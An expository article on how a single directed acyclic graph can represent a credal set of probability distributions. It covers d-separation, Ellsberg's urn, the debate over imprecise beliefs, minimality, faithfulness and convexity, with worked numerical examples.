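# How a single directed graph represents a set of probability distributions

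## Background: one distribution with its graph, and beliefs as a set of distributions

A Bayesian network compactly represents a probability distribution over several variables. It consists of a table of probabilities for each variable and a diagram in which arrows join the variables. Researchers in artificial intelligence, genetics, economics, statistics and philosophy use these networks, partly because the arrows make it easy to see which variables are irrelevant to one another once certain facts are known.

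An ordinary Bayesian network describes a single distribution. Some philosophers and statisticians hold that a person with little or conflicting evidence should not commit to a single distribution, and that a set of distributions represents that person's beliefs better. That person may still want to draw one graph, but its meaning is not obvious, because a simple condition on one distribution corresponds to several different conditions on a set.

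### The graph and the product formula

In a directed graph, each node stands for a variable, and arrows connect some of the nodes. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a directed graph in which following the arrows forward from a node never leads back to that node. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. The descendants of A are all the nodes one can reach from A by following arrows forward, and its non-descendants are all the other nodes except A itself.

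An example graph has three yes-or-no variables, flu, fever and cough, with one arrow from flu to fever and another from flu to cough. Flu is the parent of both symptoms, and neither symptom is a descendant of the other.

The Markov condition connects a graph to a distribution. It requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Two variables X and Y are independent given Z when P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z) for all values x, y and z with P(z) > 0. In the example, the condition requires fever and cough to be independent given flu, so once a doctor knows whether the patient has flu, the cough is no further evidence about the fever.

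The Markov condition also has a numerical form, the product formula:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A distribution that satisfies this formula factorises along the graph. The formula follows from the Markov condition if the variables are listed with parents before children. The chain rule, which holds for every distribution, gives P(flu, fever, cough) = P(flu) · P(fever | flu) · P(cough | flu, fever). Under the Markov condition, cough is independent of fever given flu, so the last factor becomes P(cough | flu). Conversely, if P(flu, fever, cough) = P(flu) · P(fever | flu) · P(cough | flu), dividing both sides by the first two factors gives P(cough | flu, fever) = P(cough | flu), which is the independence required by the Markov condition. The same equivalence holds for every DAG, by a theorem in *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent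 Variables* (2017).

Suppose 10% of patients have flu, fever occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 10% of those without, and cough occurs in 70% and 20%. The probability that a patient has all three is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The network needs five numbers: one for flu, two for fever and two for cough. An unrestricted distribution over three yes-or-no variables needs seven, because there are eight combinations and their probabilities must add up to one. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. For ten yes-or-no variables, an unrestricted distribution needs 1,023 numbers, while a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 80.

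### d-separation

The Markov condition lists some independencies directly and implies others. A graphical test called d-separation finds the implied ones without any arithmetic. The test is based on the three ways two arrows can meet at a middle node.

In a chain, A → B → C, information passes between A and C through B, and knowing B blocks the chain. For example, flu causes fever, and fever keeps people at home, so flu and absence from work go together. If flu affects absence only through fever, then anyone who already knows whether a person has a fever learns nothing more about their absence from hearing whether they have the flu.

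A fork, A ← B → C, has a common parent in the middle, as in the flu example. Across all patients, fever and cough are correlated, since 17% of patients have a fever but about 30% of those with a cough do. Among patients with flu, 80% have a fever whether or not they cough. Here too, knowing the middle node blocks the connection.

A collider, A → B ← C, has two arrows pointing into the middle node, and it works the opposite way. Suppose a car fails to start exactly when its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and that each fault independently has a 10% chance. If we don't know whether the car starts, learning the state of the tank doesn't change the probability of a flat battery. Once the car has failed to start, that probability rises to about 53%, and if the driver then finds the tank empty, it drops back to 10%. Verma and Pearl (2013) note in *Causal Networks* that two unrelated causes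 of a symptom may become related when someone observes the symptom. Observing a descendant of the collider has a similar, usually weaker effect. For example, the driver being late for work is some evidence that the car failed to start, so observing it also makes the battery and the tank dependent.

The general test combines these cases. A trail is a path that can follow arrows in either direction. A set of nodes L blocks a trail if the trail contains an intermediate non-collider that is in L, or a collider that is not in L and has no descendants in L. The set L d-separates two groups of nodes when it blocks every trail between them.

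*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) gives an example in which both kinds of blocking matter. Node 2 has arrows to nodes 3 and 4, which both have arrows to node 5, and node 5 has an arrow to node 6. Knowing only node 2 separates 3 from 4, because it blocks the fork through 2 and the collider at 5 stays closed. Knowing both 2 and 6 does not separate them, because node 6 is a descendant of the collider, so knowing it opens the trail through 5.

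The same authors show that an algorithm can carry out the test in time proportional to the number of arrows. They also use the test to find which tables matter for a given question. They give each variable an extra parent node that stands for its table, then check which of these nodes are d-separated from the variable in question. In the flu network, the table for cough does not affect the probability of fever, because the only trail between them runs through a collider at cough. A doctor who is unsure how often flu causes coughing can therefore still give an exact probability of fever. Once the doctor observes that the patient is coughing, the trail opens and uncertainty about that table starts to matter.

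### M(G), the distributions that fit a graph

Even without numbers, a graph G determines a class of distributions, M(G), consisting of all those that factorise along G. For the flu graph, any choice of five numbers between 0 and 1 gives a member of M(G), and every member arises this way.

Geiger and colleagues state that if a set L d-separates J from K, then J and K are independent given L in every member of M(G), and that otherwise they are dependent given L in at least one member. Geiger and Pearl (2013) give a stronger result in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, that for every DAG there is a single distribution with exactly the independencies the graph displays.

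Other members of M(G) have more independencies than the graph displays. If fever were equally common with and without flu, the distribution would still factorise along the flu graph, although the arrow between flu and fever would be unnecessary. A distribution in which all the variables are independent belongs to M(G) for every graph over those variables. Only missing arrows exclude distributions, so adding an arrow can enlarge M(G) but never shrink it, and when arrows join every pair of nodes, M(G) contains every distribution over the variables.

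Different graphs can have the same M(G). The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all require only that A and C be independent given B. The collider A → B ← C is in a different class because it requires A and C to be unconditionally independent. The direction of an arrow therefore need not indicate causation. *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models* (2013) distinguishes the causal interpretation of a DAG from its use to represent the set of probability measures that satisfy its Markov condition.

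In this last sense every DAG represents a set of distributions, whether or not anyone has ambiguous beliefs. But M(G) is far too large to plausibly represent a person's beliefs. For the flu graph, it includes distributions in which almost everyone has flu and others in which almost nobody does. A person's set of distributions reflects that person's evidence, and it may or may not lie inside M(G).

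### Why someone might hold several distributions

The standard example is an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It contains ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a marble at random and offers two choices, first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
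|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $66.67 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.33 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, although some experiments suggest that this pattern is rarer than researchers usually suppose (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). No single distribution justifies both preferences for someone who maximises expected payoff. Preferring I to II requires red to be more probable than blue, but preferring IV to III requires blue-or-yellow to be more probable than red-or-yellow, which makes blue more probable than red. Both preferences are compatible with a set of distributions that all give red a probability of 1/3 but give blue probabilities ranging from 0 to 2/3.

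Real evidence is often like this, and the words people use for it can hide how wide the range is. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies judged a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year to be a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the chairman and his colleagues had assumed. He then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed on the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. If one distribution represents each member's opinion, the probability of an attack ranges from about 0.2 to 0.8 across the Board.

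Kent's remedy was to tie words to ranges of odds, so that "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. He kept the word "possible", without modifiers, for important matters where the evidence didn't support any odds and he thought the estimator could say only that the event was neither certain nor impossible.

Sets of distributions also arise when a person knows the probabilities of two events but not how the events are related. If X has probability 0.6 and Y has probability 0.7, the probability that both occur can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. The lower bound is the least possible overlap, 0.6 + 0.7 − 1, and the upper bound is the smaller of the two probabilities. If every distribution in the set must factorise along a graph with no arrow between X and Y, the probability of both is exactly 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

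### Bounds, averages and updating

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents one person's ambiguous or imprecise beliefs. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. (If an infinite set has no smallest or largest value, the greatest lower bound or least upper bound takes its place.) In the urn, blue has lower probability 0 and upper probability 2/3. The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability of its complement, so the lower probability of "not blue" is 1/3. Lower and upper expectations of bets are defined in the same way, and the last two columns of the table above list them.

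The set carries more information than these bounds. The probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but in every distribution in the set they add up to exactly 2/3, which the two intervals do not show.

Many results about credal sets concern weighted averages. A weighted average of distributions is their sum after each is multiplied by a weight, where the weights are at least zero and add up to one. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The convex hull of a set is the set of all weighted averages of its members. An extreme point of a convex set is a member that is not a weighted average of other members.

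The urn can hold any whole number of blue marbles from 0 to 60, so there are 61 possible compositions and 61 distributions. This set is not convex, because averaging the distributions for an urn with no blue marbles and an urn with one gives blue a probability of 1/180, which is impossible with ninety marbles. The convex hull contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and blue any probability from 0 to 2/3. Its only extreme points are the distributions for the urn with no blue marbles and the urn with no yellow ones.

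Taking the hull does not change any lower or upper expectation. A bet's expected payoff under an average of two distributions is the same average of its expected payoffs under each, so it never falls outside their range. One can therefore find the bounds for a bet on the urn by checking only the two extreme points. Independence has several versions for a set of distributions, though it has only one meaning for a single distribution.

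The usual way to update a set of distributions is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. After learning an event E, the person discards the members that gave E probability zero and replaces each remaining distribution p with p(· | E). Suppose someone draws a marble and reports only that it is not yellow. If the urn has b blue marbles, the probability of red becomes 30/(30 + b). It was exactly 1/3 before the report, and now it ranges from 1/3, when there are sixty blue marbles, to 1, when there are none.

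### Two readings of a credal set

The same set of distributions can have different interpretations. On the sensitivity-analysis reading, one distribution is correct but unknown, and the set lists the candidates. An analyst works through all of them to see how much the answer depends on the choice. On the set-as-belief reading, the set itself is the person's opinion, and no single distribution correctly describes that opinion. Peter Walley, a statistician whose 1991 book shaped the field, also distinguishes a correct but unknown probability from genuine indeterminacy.

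The philosopher Isaac Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, criticises his colleagues for confusing two readings of a set of distributions. He calls the sensitivity-analysis reading, as applied to a person's own opinion, the "black box" construal. On this construal the person has one distribution, and the set lists hypotheses about what it is. Orthodox Bayesians can accept this, because anyone may fail to measure their own degrees of belief precisely. Levi defends the "permissibility" construal, on which the person's beliefs may themselves consist of several distributions, each permissible for calculating expected payoffs. He thinks even a superhuman reasoner should sometimes have indeterminate beliefs, because the evidence would make any exact number arbitrary.

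The difference affects which choices are reasonable. If one unknown distribution governs a person's choices, then anyone who picks bet I over bet II in Ellsberg's problem should also pick III over IV, whatever that distribution is. On Levi's view, a person may choose any option that is best under at least one permissible distribution, and may then use a further test, such as avoiding the worst outcome, to decide among those options. Each of the four bets is best in its pair under some permissible distribution, so picking I and then IV is reasonable.

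The difference also matters for graphs. If exactly one distribution is correct and the person is sure that it factorises along a certain graph, any candidate that does not is ruled out, so every member of the set should factorise along the graph. If the set itself is the belief, it is less clear whether the requirement to fit the graph should apply to each member or to the set as a whole. Averages raise a similar problem, because an average of two possible urns may not be a possible urn, yet Levi defines a person's credal state as a convex set, which always includes the averages.

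Kent's story contains both situations. The chairman who puzzled over "serious possibility" wanted to know what odds the estimate's writers had in mind, so for him a range of odds was a list of hypotheses about what they meant. But Kent also allowed that the Soviet leaders might not yet have decided whether to attack. In that case, an estimator who declines to give odds has no number in mind to withhold.

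### The dispute over imprecise beliefs

It is controversial whether a reasonable person should ever hold a set of distributions as a belief. The philosopher James M. Joyce argues in favour by distinguishing the weight of evidence from its balance. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another, of unknown bias, has never been tossed. The balance of evidence is even for both coins, but there is far more evidence about the first. A single distribution gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both, whereas a credal set can give exactly 0.5 for the tossed coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the untossed one.

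Defenders of single distributions answer that the difference shows up in how beliefs respond to new evidence, because one more toss should barely move an opinion that rests on a hundred tosses but should move the other a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counters that this does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the tossed coin. It also concedes that, for sets of distributions, the width of the range is not a good measure of the weight of evidence, since two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave a wide range even when there is plenty of evidence.

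The best-known argument against imprecise beliefs is that they can permit bad choices. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, imagines a person who cares only about money and whose probability for some claim H ranges from 10% to 80%. She is offered two bets, one right after the other, and knows beforehand that she will be offered both. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so turning down both is a mistake whatever she thinks about H. A person with a single probability never makes this mistake, since bet A is worth taking at any probability up to 60% and bet B at any probability from 40% upwards. Over the range from 10% to 80%, bet A's expected payoff runs from −$5 to $12.50 and bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. A permissive rule, such as Levi's, therefore lets her refuse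 each bet.

Elga argues that stricter rules avoid the mistake but have other problems. If she must bet as though her probability were the midpoint, 45%, then her evidence fixes exact betting odds, and there is little reason to object to exact probabilities. He also considers rules that make her second choice depend on her first, but rejects them because, when she is offered bet B, her beliefs and the payoffs she faces are the same whether or not she refused bet A.

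Two years later, Elga (2012) withdrew part of this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A person who always picks the option with the best lower expectation, and foresees that she will keep doing so, takes both bets, because she can see that accepting A will lead her to accept B for a sure $5, while refusing A will lead her to refuse B. A drawback of the rule is that it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that someone with imprecise beliefs can choose reasonably over time. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also defends imprecise beliefs against Elga's argument.

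## The DAG condition: every distribution in the set fits the same graph

The DAG condition is the simplest way to extend the Markov condition from one distribution to a credal set: it applies the Markov condition to every member. Under this condition, a DAG G represents a credal set K when every distribution in K factorises along G. Equivalently, K is a subset of M(G), the set of all distributions that factorise along G.

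Suppose a doctor accepts the flu graph but is unsure of the probabilities. She thinks that between 5% and 20% of patients have flu, that fever occurs in 60% to 90% of patients with flu and 5% to 15% of the others, and that cough occurs in 50% to 80% of patients with flu and 10% to 30% of the others. Her credal set contains one distribution for each choice of five probabilities from these ranges. All of them factorise along the flu graph, so the graph represents the set, however wide the ranges are. If she adds one distribution under which a cough makes fever more likely among patients with flu, the flu graph no longer represents her set.

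The condition can also be stated in terms of independence. Mauá and Cozman (2020), in *Thirty years of credal networks*, call two variables completely independent when they are independent under every distribution in the set, and define conditional complete independence in the same way. G therefore represents K exactly when each variable is completely independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Cozman's *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* uses the term "strict" independence instead, which he credits to the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld.

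The condition is routine to check for a finite set of distributions. One lists the variables with parents before children, then checks, for each distribution, whether each variable is independent, given its parents, of the other variables before it in the list. With ten variables and twenty distributions, this takes at most two hundred tests.

The distributions in the set need not have any probabilities in common. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) uses a different notion of independence, which does compare distributions. It gives each distribution in a family a non-random label, called a "regime", and counts a variable as independent of the regime given Z if the variable's conditional distribution given Z is the same in all regimes. If fever were independent of the regime given flu, the rate of fever among flu patients would be the same in all the doctor's distributions.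 The DAG condition lets that rate range from 60% to 90%, because it concerns only how the variables are related within each distribution.

### Representing a set and determining it

A graph and the tables at its nodes completely determine a single distribution, because the product formula gives the probability of every combination of values. But a graph that represents a credal set often does not determine that set, even when we know which distributions are possible at each node.

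Suppose a mint has made two coins to the same specification, so they have the same probability of heads, either 0.3 or 0.6, and their tosses are independent in either case. The credal set has two members, and the graph with two nodes and no arrow represents it. Someone who sees only the graph and the local possibilities knows that each coin's probability of heads is 0.3 or 0.6, which allows four combinations. In the original set, the probability of exactly one head is 0.42 or 0.48. The two extra combinations, in which the coins differ, raise the upper bound to 0.54.

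Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu (2021), in *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences*, use an example of the same form, with two distributions at each node and only two of the four products in the set. They require every member to fit the graph but do not require the set to contain every product of local choices. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) notes that when a network begins with the local sets, several joint credal sets can satisfy all its constraints, so it has no unique extension. Cano, Gómez-Olmedo and Moral (2007), in *Credal Nets with Probabilities Estimated with an Extreme Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, distinguish separately specified networks, where the modeller gives the local sets and builds the joint set from them, from globally specified networks, where the modeller gives only the joint set.

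### What follows directly from the definition

When beliefs are precise, K contains a single distribution P, so K is a subset of M(G) exactly when P belongs to M(G). The DAG condition then reduces to the ordinary Markov condition.

If G represents K, it also represents every subset of K, since a subset of K is also a subset of M(G). Someone who rules out some members of a credal set can therefore keep the graph. Someone who updates on evidence may need a different graph, because Bayes' rule changes the distributions themselves. The collider graph for the car fits the distribution before the driver tries the key, but not the updated distribution after the car fails to start, because the battery and the tank are then dependent.

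A complete graph, in which an arrow joins every pair of nodes, represents every credal set over its variables, because its product formula is the chain rule. Knowing that some graph represents a credal set therefore gives no information about the set. It is more useful to know how many arrows a graph can leave out and still represent the set.

### When each member has its own graph

The DAG condition requires every distribution in the set to fit the same graph. If each only had to fit some graph with missing arrows, different distributions could fit different graphs. Suppose a researcher studying stress, poor sleep and headaches has two hypotheses, each with its own distribution.

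Under P₁, stress and headaches occur independently, each with probability 0.5, and both disturb sleep. The probability of poor sleep is 0.2 with neither, 0.6 with one and 0.9 with both. The graph is a collider, stress → sleep ← headaches. Under P₂, stress again has probability 0.5, but it causes headaches only through poor sleep. Poor sleep has probability 0.8 with stress and 0.2 without, and headaches have probability 0.8 after poor sleep and 0.2 otherwise. The graph is a chain, stress → sleep → headaches.

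| Probability of headaches given | P₁ (collider) | P₂ (chain) |
|---|---|---|
| stress | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| no stress | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| poor sleep and stress | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| poor sleep and no stress | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Under P₁, stress and headaches are independent, but they become dependent given how someone slept. Under P₂, they are dependent, but become independent given how someone slept.

No graph with two arrows fits both distributions, although each fits such a graph on its own. There are twelve two-arrow graphs over three variables, since each leaves one of the three pairs unconnected and can point its two arrows in four ways. A graph without an arrow between stress and sleep requires the two to be independent, either unconditionally or given headaches. Under P₁ they are dependent in both senses, since poor sleep has probability 0.75 with stress and 0.4 without, and 0.9 and 0.6 among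 people with headaches. P₁ is symmetric in stress and headaches, so headaches and sleep are also dependent, both unconditionally and given stress. That leaves the four graphs without an arrow between stress and headaches. Three of them (the two chains and the fork) require stress and headaches to be independent given sleep, which is false under P₁. The fourth, the collider, requires them to be unconditionally independent, which is false under P₂.

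A graph with fewer than two arrows cannot work either, because any distribution that fits it also fits a two-arrow graph. Only the complete graphs represent {P₁, P₂}, and they also represent every other set of distributions over these variables.

This result does not depend on how many members favour each hypothesis. If a credal set contains a thousand distributions that fit the chain and P₁ is the only one that does not, a graph that represents the whole set must still be complete. The DAG condition applies to every member, however implausible, so a single unusual distribution can remove all the information from the graph. The researcher could drop P₁ or keep two separate sets, each with its own graph, but either way she would no longer be describing all her beliefs with one informative graph.

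### The smallest common graph for a fixed order

Many credal sets have an informative common graph. A simple recipe gives the smallest one if the variables have a fixed order, with arrows running only from earlier variables to later ones, and if every distribution in the set is strictly positive, meaning it gives every combination of values a probability above zero.

A set of earlier variables is sufficient for X under a distribution P if X is independent of all the other earlier variables given that set. In a graph that respects the order, the parents of X must be sufficient for X under every distribution that fits the graph.

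Adding earlier variables to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. This is an instance of weak union, a rule for reasoning about independence that Matzkevich and Abramson (2013) list in *Deriving a Minimal I-map of a Belief Network*. If X is independent of Y and W together given Z, then X is independent of Y given Z and W. For example, if flu is sufficient for cough, then flu and fever together are also sufficient, although fever adds no information about cough beyond what flu provides.

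The other rule is that if two sets S and T are both sufficient for X, the variables they share are sufficient too. Either S or T alone is enough to calculate the probability of X given all the earlier variables. Changing a variable that is in S but not in T does not affect the calculation from T, so it cannot change the probability of X. Because every combination of values has positive probability, one can make this change while holding everything else fixed. The probability of X therefore depends only on the shared variables, so each variable has a single smallest sufficient set under P, which is contained in every other sufficient set.

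This rule can fail for distributions that are not strictly positive. Suppose two earlier variables are the temperature in Celsius and the temperature in Fahrenheit, and a later variable is ice-cream sales. Either temperature is sufficient by itself, but the intersection of {Celsius} and {Fahrenheit} is the empty set, which is not sufficient. Combinations in which the two readings disagree have probability zero, so neither reading can change while the other stays fixed.

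A graph represents K if each variable's parents are the union of its smallest sufficient sets under the members of K. Under any member, the parents include the smallest sufficient set for that member, and by weak union the set stays sufficient when the other parents are added. This graph is also the smallest that respects the order and represents K. In any other such graph, a variable's parents are sufficient under every member, so they include every member's smallest sufficient set and hence their union. The argument works for infinite credal sets as well as finite ones.

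*Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures* (Peña, 2011) proves the corresponding result for graphs drawn by different experts. Peña first converts each expert's graph to the chosen order, adding arrows where necessary, and then takes the union of their arrows. For that order, the union is the only minimal graph for the independencies that all the experts' graphs share. Matzkevich and Abramson had proposed the same union for combining expert opinions, along with two algorithms for the conversion. Peña gives a five-variable counterexample in which both algorithms add unnecessary arrows, and he corrects them by specifying which childless node they must remove first.

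Under this recipe, greater ambiguity can only add arrows. If the set of distributions grows while the order of the variables stays the same, each variable keeps all its parents and may gain more. Narrowing the set may make some arrows unnecessary.

The order of the variables can greatly affect how many arrows the graph needs, even for one distribution. In an example from Matzkevich and Abramson, an unobservable event c has separate effects b₁ to bₙ. If c comes first, the smallest graph has one arrow from c to each effect. If c comes last, the smallest graph is complete, because the effects are all correlated and no earlier variable accounts for the correlation. With ten effects, the first order gives ten arrows and the second gives 55.

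Choosing the best order is hard. Peña defines the best common graph for a list of graphs as the one that needs the fewest probabilities in its tables. He proves that finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. His proof uses at least three graphs, and he leaves open whether the problem is as hard for two.

Even with a good order, the union over many graphs can be too dense for practical use. Torrijos, Puerta and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Greedy Algorithm for Scalable Bayesian Network Fusion via Minimum Cut Analysis*, describe the usual method as all-or-nothing, because the combined network must include every dependency that appears in at least one input. Their algorithm starts from the union and deletes arrows. For each arrow, it computes how many connections must be cut in each input network to separate the two variables, given certain others, and it deletes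 the arrows with the lowest average. In their simulations, the resulting network is about as large as the original ones. This is reasonable if the aim is a usable summary of several networks. But the final graph can lack an arrow that one of the inputs requires, and it then fails the DAG condition for the whole collection.

### Minimality and faithfulness

A graph is minimal for a distribution if the distribution factorises along it but not along any graph obtained by deleting one of its arrows. This idea extends to a credal set K in two ways. G is set-level minimal if it represents K but no graph obtained by deleting one of its arrows does, which means that each arrow is necessary for at least one distribution in K. G is member-level minimal if it is minimal for every distribution in K, so that each arrow is necessary for all of them.

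Let F be the flu distribution with the original numbers, under which 17% of all patients have a fever and 25% have a cough. Suppose a doctor knows these overall rates but not which symptom is linked to flu. Under Q₁, fever has the same link to flu as in F, but 25% of patients cough whether or not they have flu. Under Q₂, cough has the same link to flu as in F, but 17% of patients have a fever whether or not they have flu.

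The flu graph represents {Q₁, Q₂}. It is minimal for the set, because deleting the arrow to fever would exclude Q₁ and deleting the arrow to cough would exclude Q₂. It is not minimal for either member, since Q₁ can be represented without the arrow to cough and Q₂ without the arrow to fever. No other graph that represents both distributions is minimal for either one, because any such graph has at least two arrows, while a graph that is minimal for one of them has only one.

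The same problem arises whenever someone is unsure whether an effect exists. Suppose a doctor puts the probability of fever between 10% and 90% for flu patients and between 5% and 15% for other patients. If any value in the first range can be paired with any value in the second, her set includes distributions in which fever is equally common in both groups. The arrow from flu to fever is unnecessary for those distributions but necessary for the rest.

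*Imprecise Bayesian Networks as Causal Models* (Kinney, 2018) distinguishes minimality for the set as a whole, which it calls "Strong Minimality", from minimality for each member. Its condition for reading the arrows causally requires every member to satisfy both the Markov condition and minimality. A set can satisfy Strong Minimality without meeting this condition, and whether a causal reading requires so much is disputed. Zhang and colleagues delete an arrow only if it is dispensable for every member. They prove that the smaller graph still works by applying the single-distribution argument to each member in turn.

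Faithfulness is a stronger requirement than minimality. A distribution is faithful to a graph G if its independencies are exactly those given by d-separation in G. A credal set is faithful to G at the set level if the independencies shared by all its members are exactly those given by d-separation in G, and at the member level if every member is faithful to G.

In the set {Q₁, Q₂}, cough is unrelated to both flu and fever under Q₁, and fever is unrelated to both flu and cough under Q₂. So fever and cough are independent under both distributions, with or without conditioning on flu. The flu graph displays only the conditional independence, while the collider fever → flu ← cough, which also represents the set, displays only the unconditional one. No graph displays exactly these two independencies, so the set is not faithful to any graph, although Q₁ and Q₂ are each faithful to a graph with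 one arrow.

The flu graph and the collider are both minimal for the set and have two arrows each, but they are not equivalent. Peña's criterion ranks the flu graph higher because it needs five probabilities instead of six. He also proves, with a four-variable example, that non-equivalent graphs can tie under this criterion.

If one member of a represented set is faithful to G, the set is faithful to G at the set level. All the members share every independency that G displays, because each of them factorises along G. They share no others, because the faithful member has no others. The set {F, Q₁} is therefore faithful to the flu graph at the set level, even though Q₁ is not.

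| Requirement on the flu graph | {F} | {F, Q₁} | {Q₁, Q₂} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member factorises along it (DAG condition) | yes | yes | yes |
| Every arrow is necessary for some member (set-level minimality) | yes | yes | yes |
| Every arrow is necessary for every member (member-level minimality) | yes | no | no |
| The shared independencies are exactly those it displays (set-level faithfulness) | yes | yes | no |
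| Each member's independencies are exactly those it displays (member-level faithfulness) | yes | no | no |

A set can be faithful as a whole even when none of its members is. For example, a graph might have four variables in two unrelated pairs, with an arrow within each pair. If only the first pair is dependent in one member and only the second pair is dependent in another, each member has an independency that the graph doesn't imply, but no such independency holds in both.

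Adding distributions from M(G) to a set can supply a missing dependency and so make G minimal or faithful for the set, and it never undoes either property. It can also add individual members for which G is not minimal or faithful, but it cannot remove any. When a person becomes less certain about the numbers, the graph may therefore describe her set as a whole better than before but some of its members worse.

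### A weaker definition that concerns only extreme points

Some definitions of a credal network require less than the DAG condition. Cano and colleagues define a credal network as a DAG together with a closed convex credal set (closed means that the set includes its own boundary) whose extreme points all factorise along the graph. The other members need not factorise. de Campos and Ji (2012), in *Strategy Selection in Influence Diagrams using Imprecise Probabilities*, also require independence only at the extreme points. They describe a credal network as representing a set of Bayesian networks that share a graph but have different numbers. This is accurate for the extreme points but need not hold for the rest of the set, because an average of two distributions that factorise along a graph may not factorise along it. Every closed convex set that satisfies the DAG condition also satisfies the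 definition of Cano and colleagues, but the converse is false.

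## Averages of distributions, and whether the set must be convex

The smallest example of an average that breaks independence uses two coins. Suppose the mint's two coins now either both have probability 0.2 of heads or both have probability 0.8, with independent tosses as before. The graph with no arrow represents the set of these two distributions but not their equally weighted average.

| Distribution | Two heads | One head | Two tails | Second coin heads, given first coin heads |
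|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (both coins 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| High (both coins 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Equal average of low and high | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Two independent fair coins | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the average, each coin has probability 0.5 of landing heads. If the coins were independent, two heads would have probability 0.25, but the average gives 0.34. The coins are dependent because the first toss is evidence about which distribution is right. If the first coin lands heads, the weight on the high distribution rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the second coin lands heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A graph for the average needs an arrow between the coins although neither affects the other, which is awkward for anyone who reads arrows as causes.

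A short formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose two events are independent under each of two distributions, which give them probabilities a₁ and b₁ in one case and a₂ and b₂ in the other. In an average with weights w and 1 − w, the probability of both events exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by

w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

For the coins this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. A true average keeps the two events independent only if the distributions assign the same probability to at least one of them.

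Averaging can destroy conditional independence in the same way. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, first presented in 1992, Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013) average two distributions over X, Y and Z under which X and Z are independent given Y. If Y is true, the distributions differ in the probability of X, but Z has probability 1/2 under both, so X and Z remain independent in the average. If Y is false, X and Z have probabilities 1/6 and 1/3 under one distribution, and 1/3 and 1/2 under the other. In the average, X and Z then occur together with probability 0.111, while the product of their separate probabilities is 0.104. Because of this small difference, the average does not factorise along X → Y → Z.

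Some sets satisfy both the DAG condition and convexity. If the doctor with the flu graph knows the exact rates of fever and cough and is unsure only how common flu is, averaging two of her distributions averages their flu rates, and the result still factorises. In general, averaging preserves the factorisation if only one number in the tables varies.

The full class M(G) is convex only when G is complete. If no arrow joins A and B, M(G) contains distributions in which every other variable is constant and A and B behave like the two coins, and A and B are dependent in the average of these distributions. A distribution that assigns probability 1 to a single value of each variable factorises along every graph, including the one with no arrows. Every distribution over finitely many values is an average of such distributions, so the convex hull of M(G) contains every distribution, whatever the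 graph.

### Keeping the set or taking its hull

We can represent the coins by giving up convexity and keeping only the low and high distributions in the set. The coins are then completely independent, because they are independent under every member, and the DAG condition holds.

The alternative is to take the convex hull and weaken the definition of independence. Two variables are strongly independent if the credal set is the convex hull of a set in which they are completely independent. The hull of the low and high distributions meets this definition, although the coins are independent only at its two extreme points. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* uses a slightly looser definition, which requires independence at every extreme point, whether or not the set is convex.

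*Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) describes strong independence as the most common choice in work on credal networks. The resulting joint set is called the strong extension. The paper motivates strong independence using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero exactly when the two are independent. Requiring zero mutual information under every distribution generally produces a non-convex set. Readers who want a convex set can take the convex hull, which has the same bounds.

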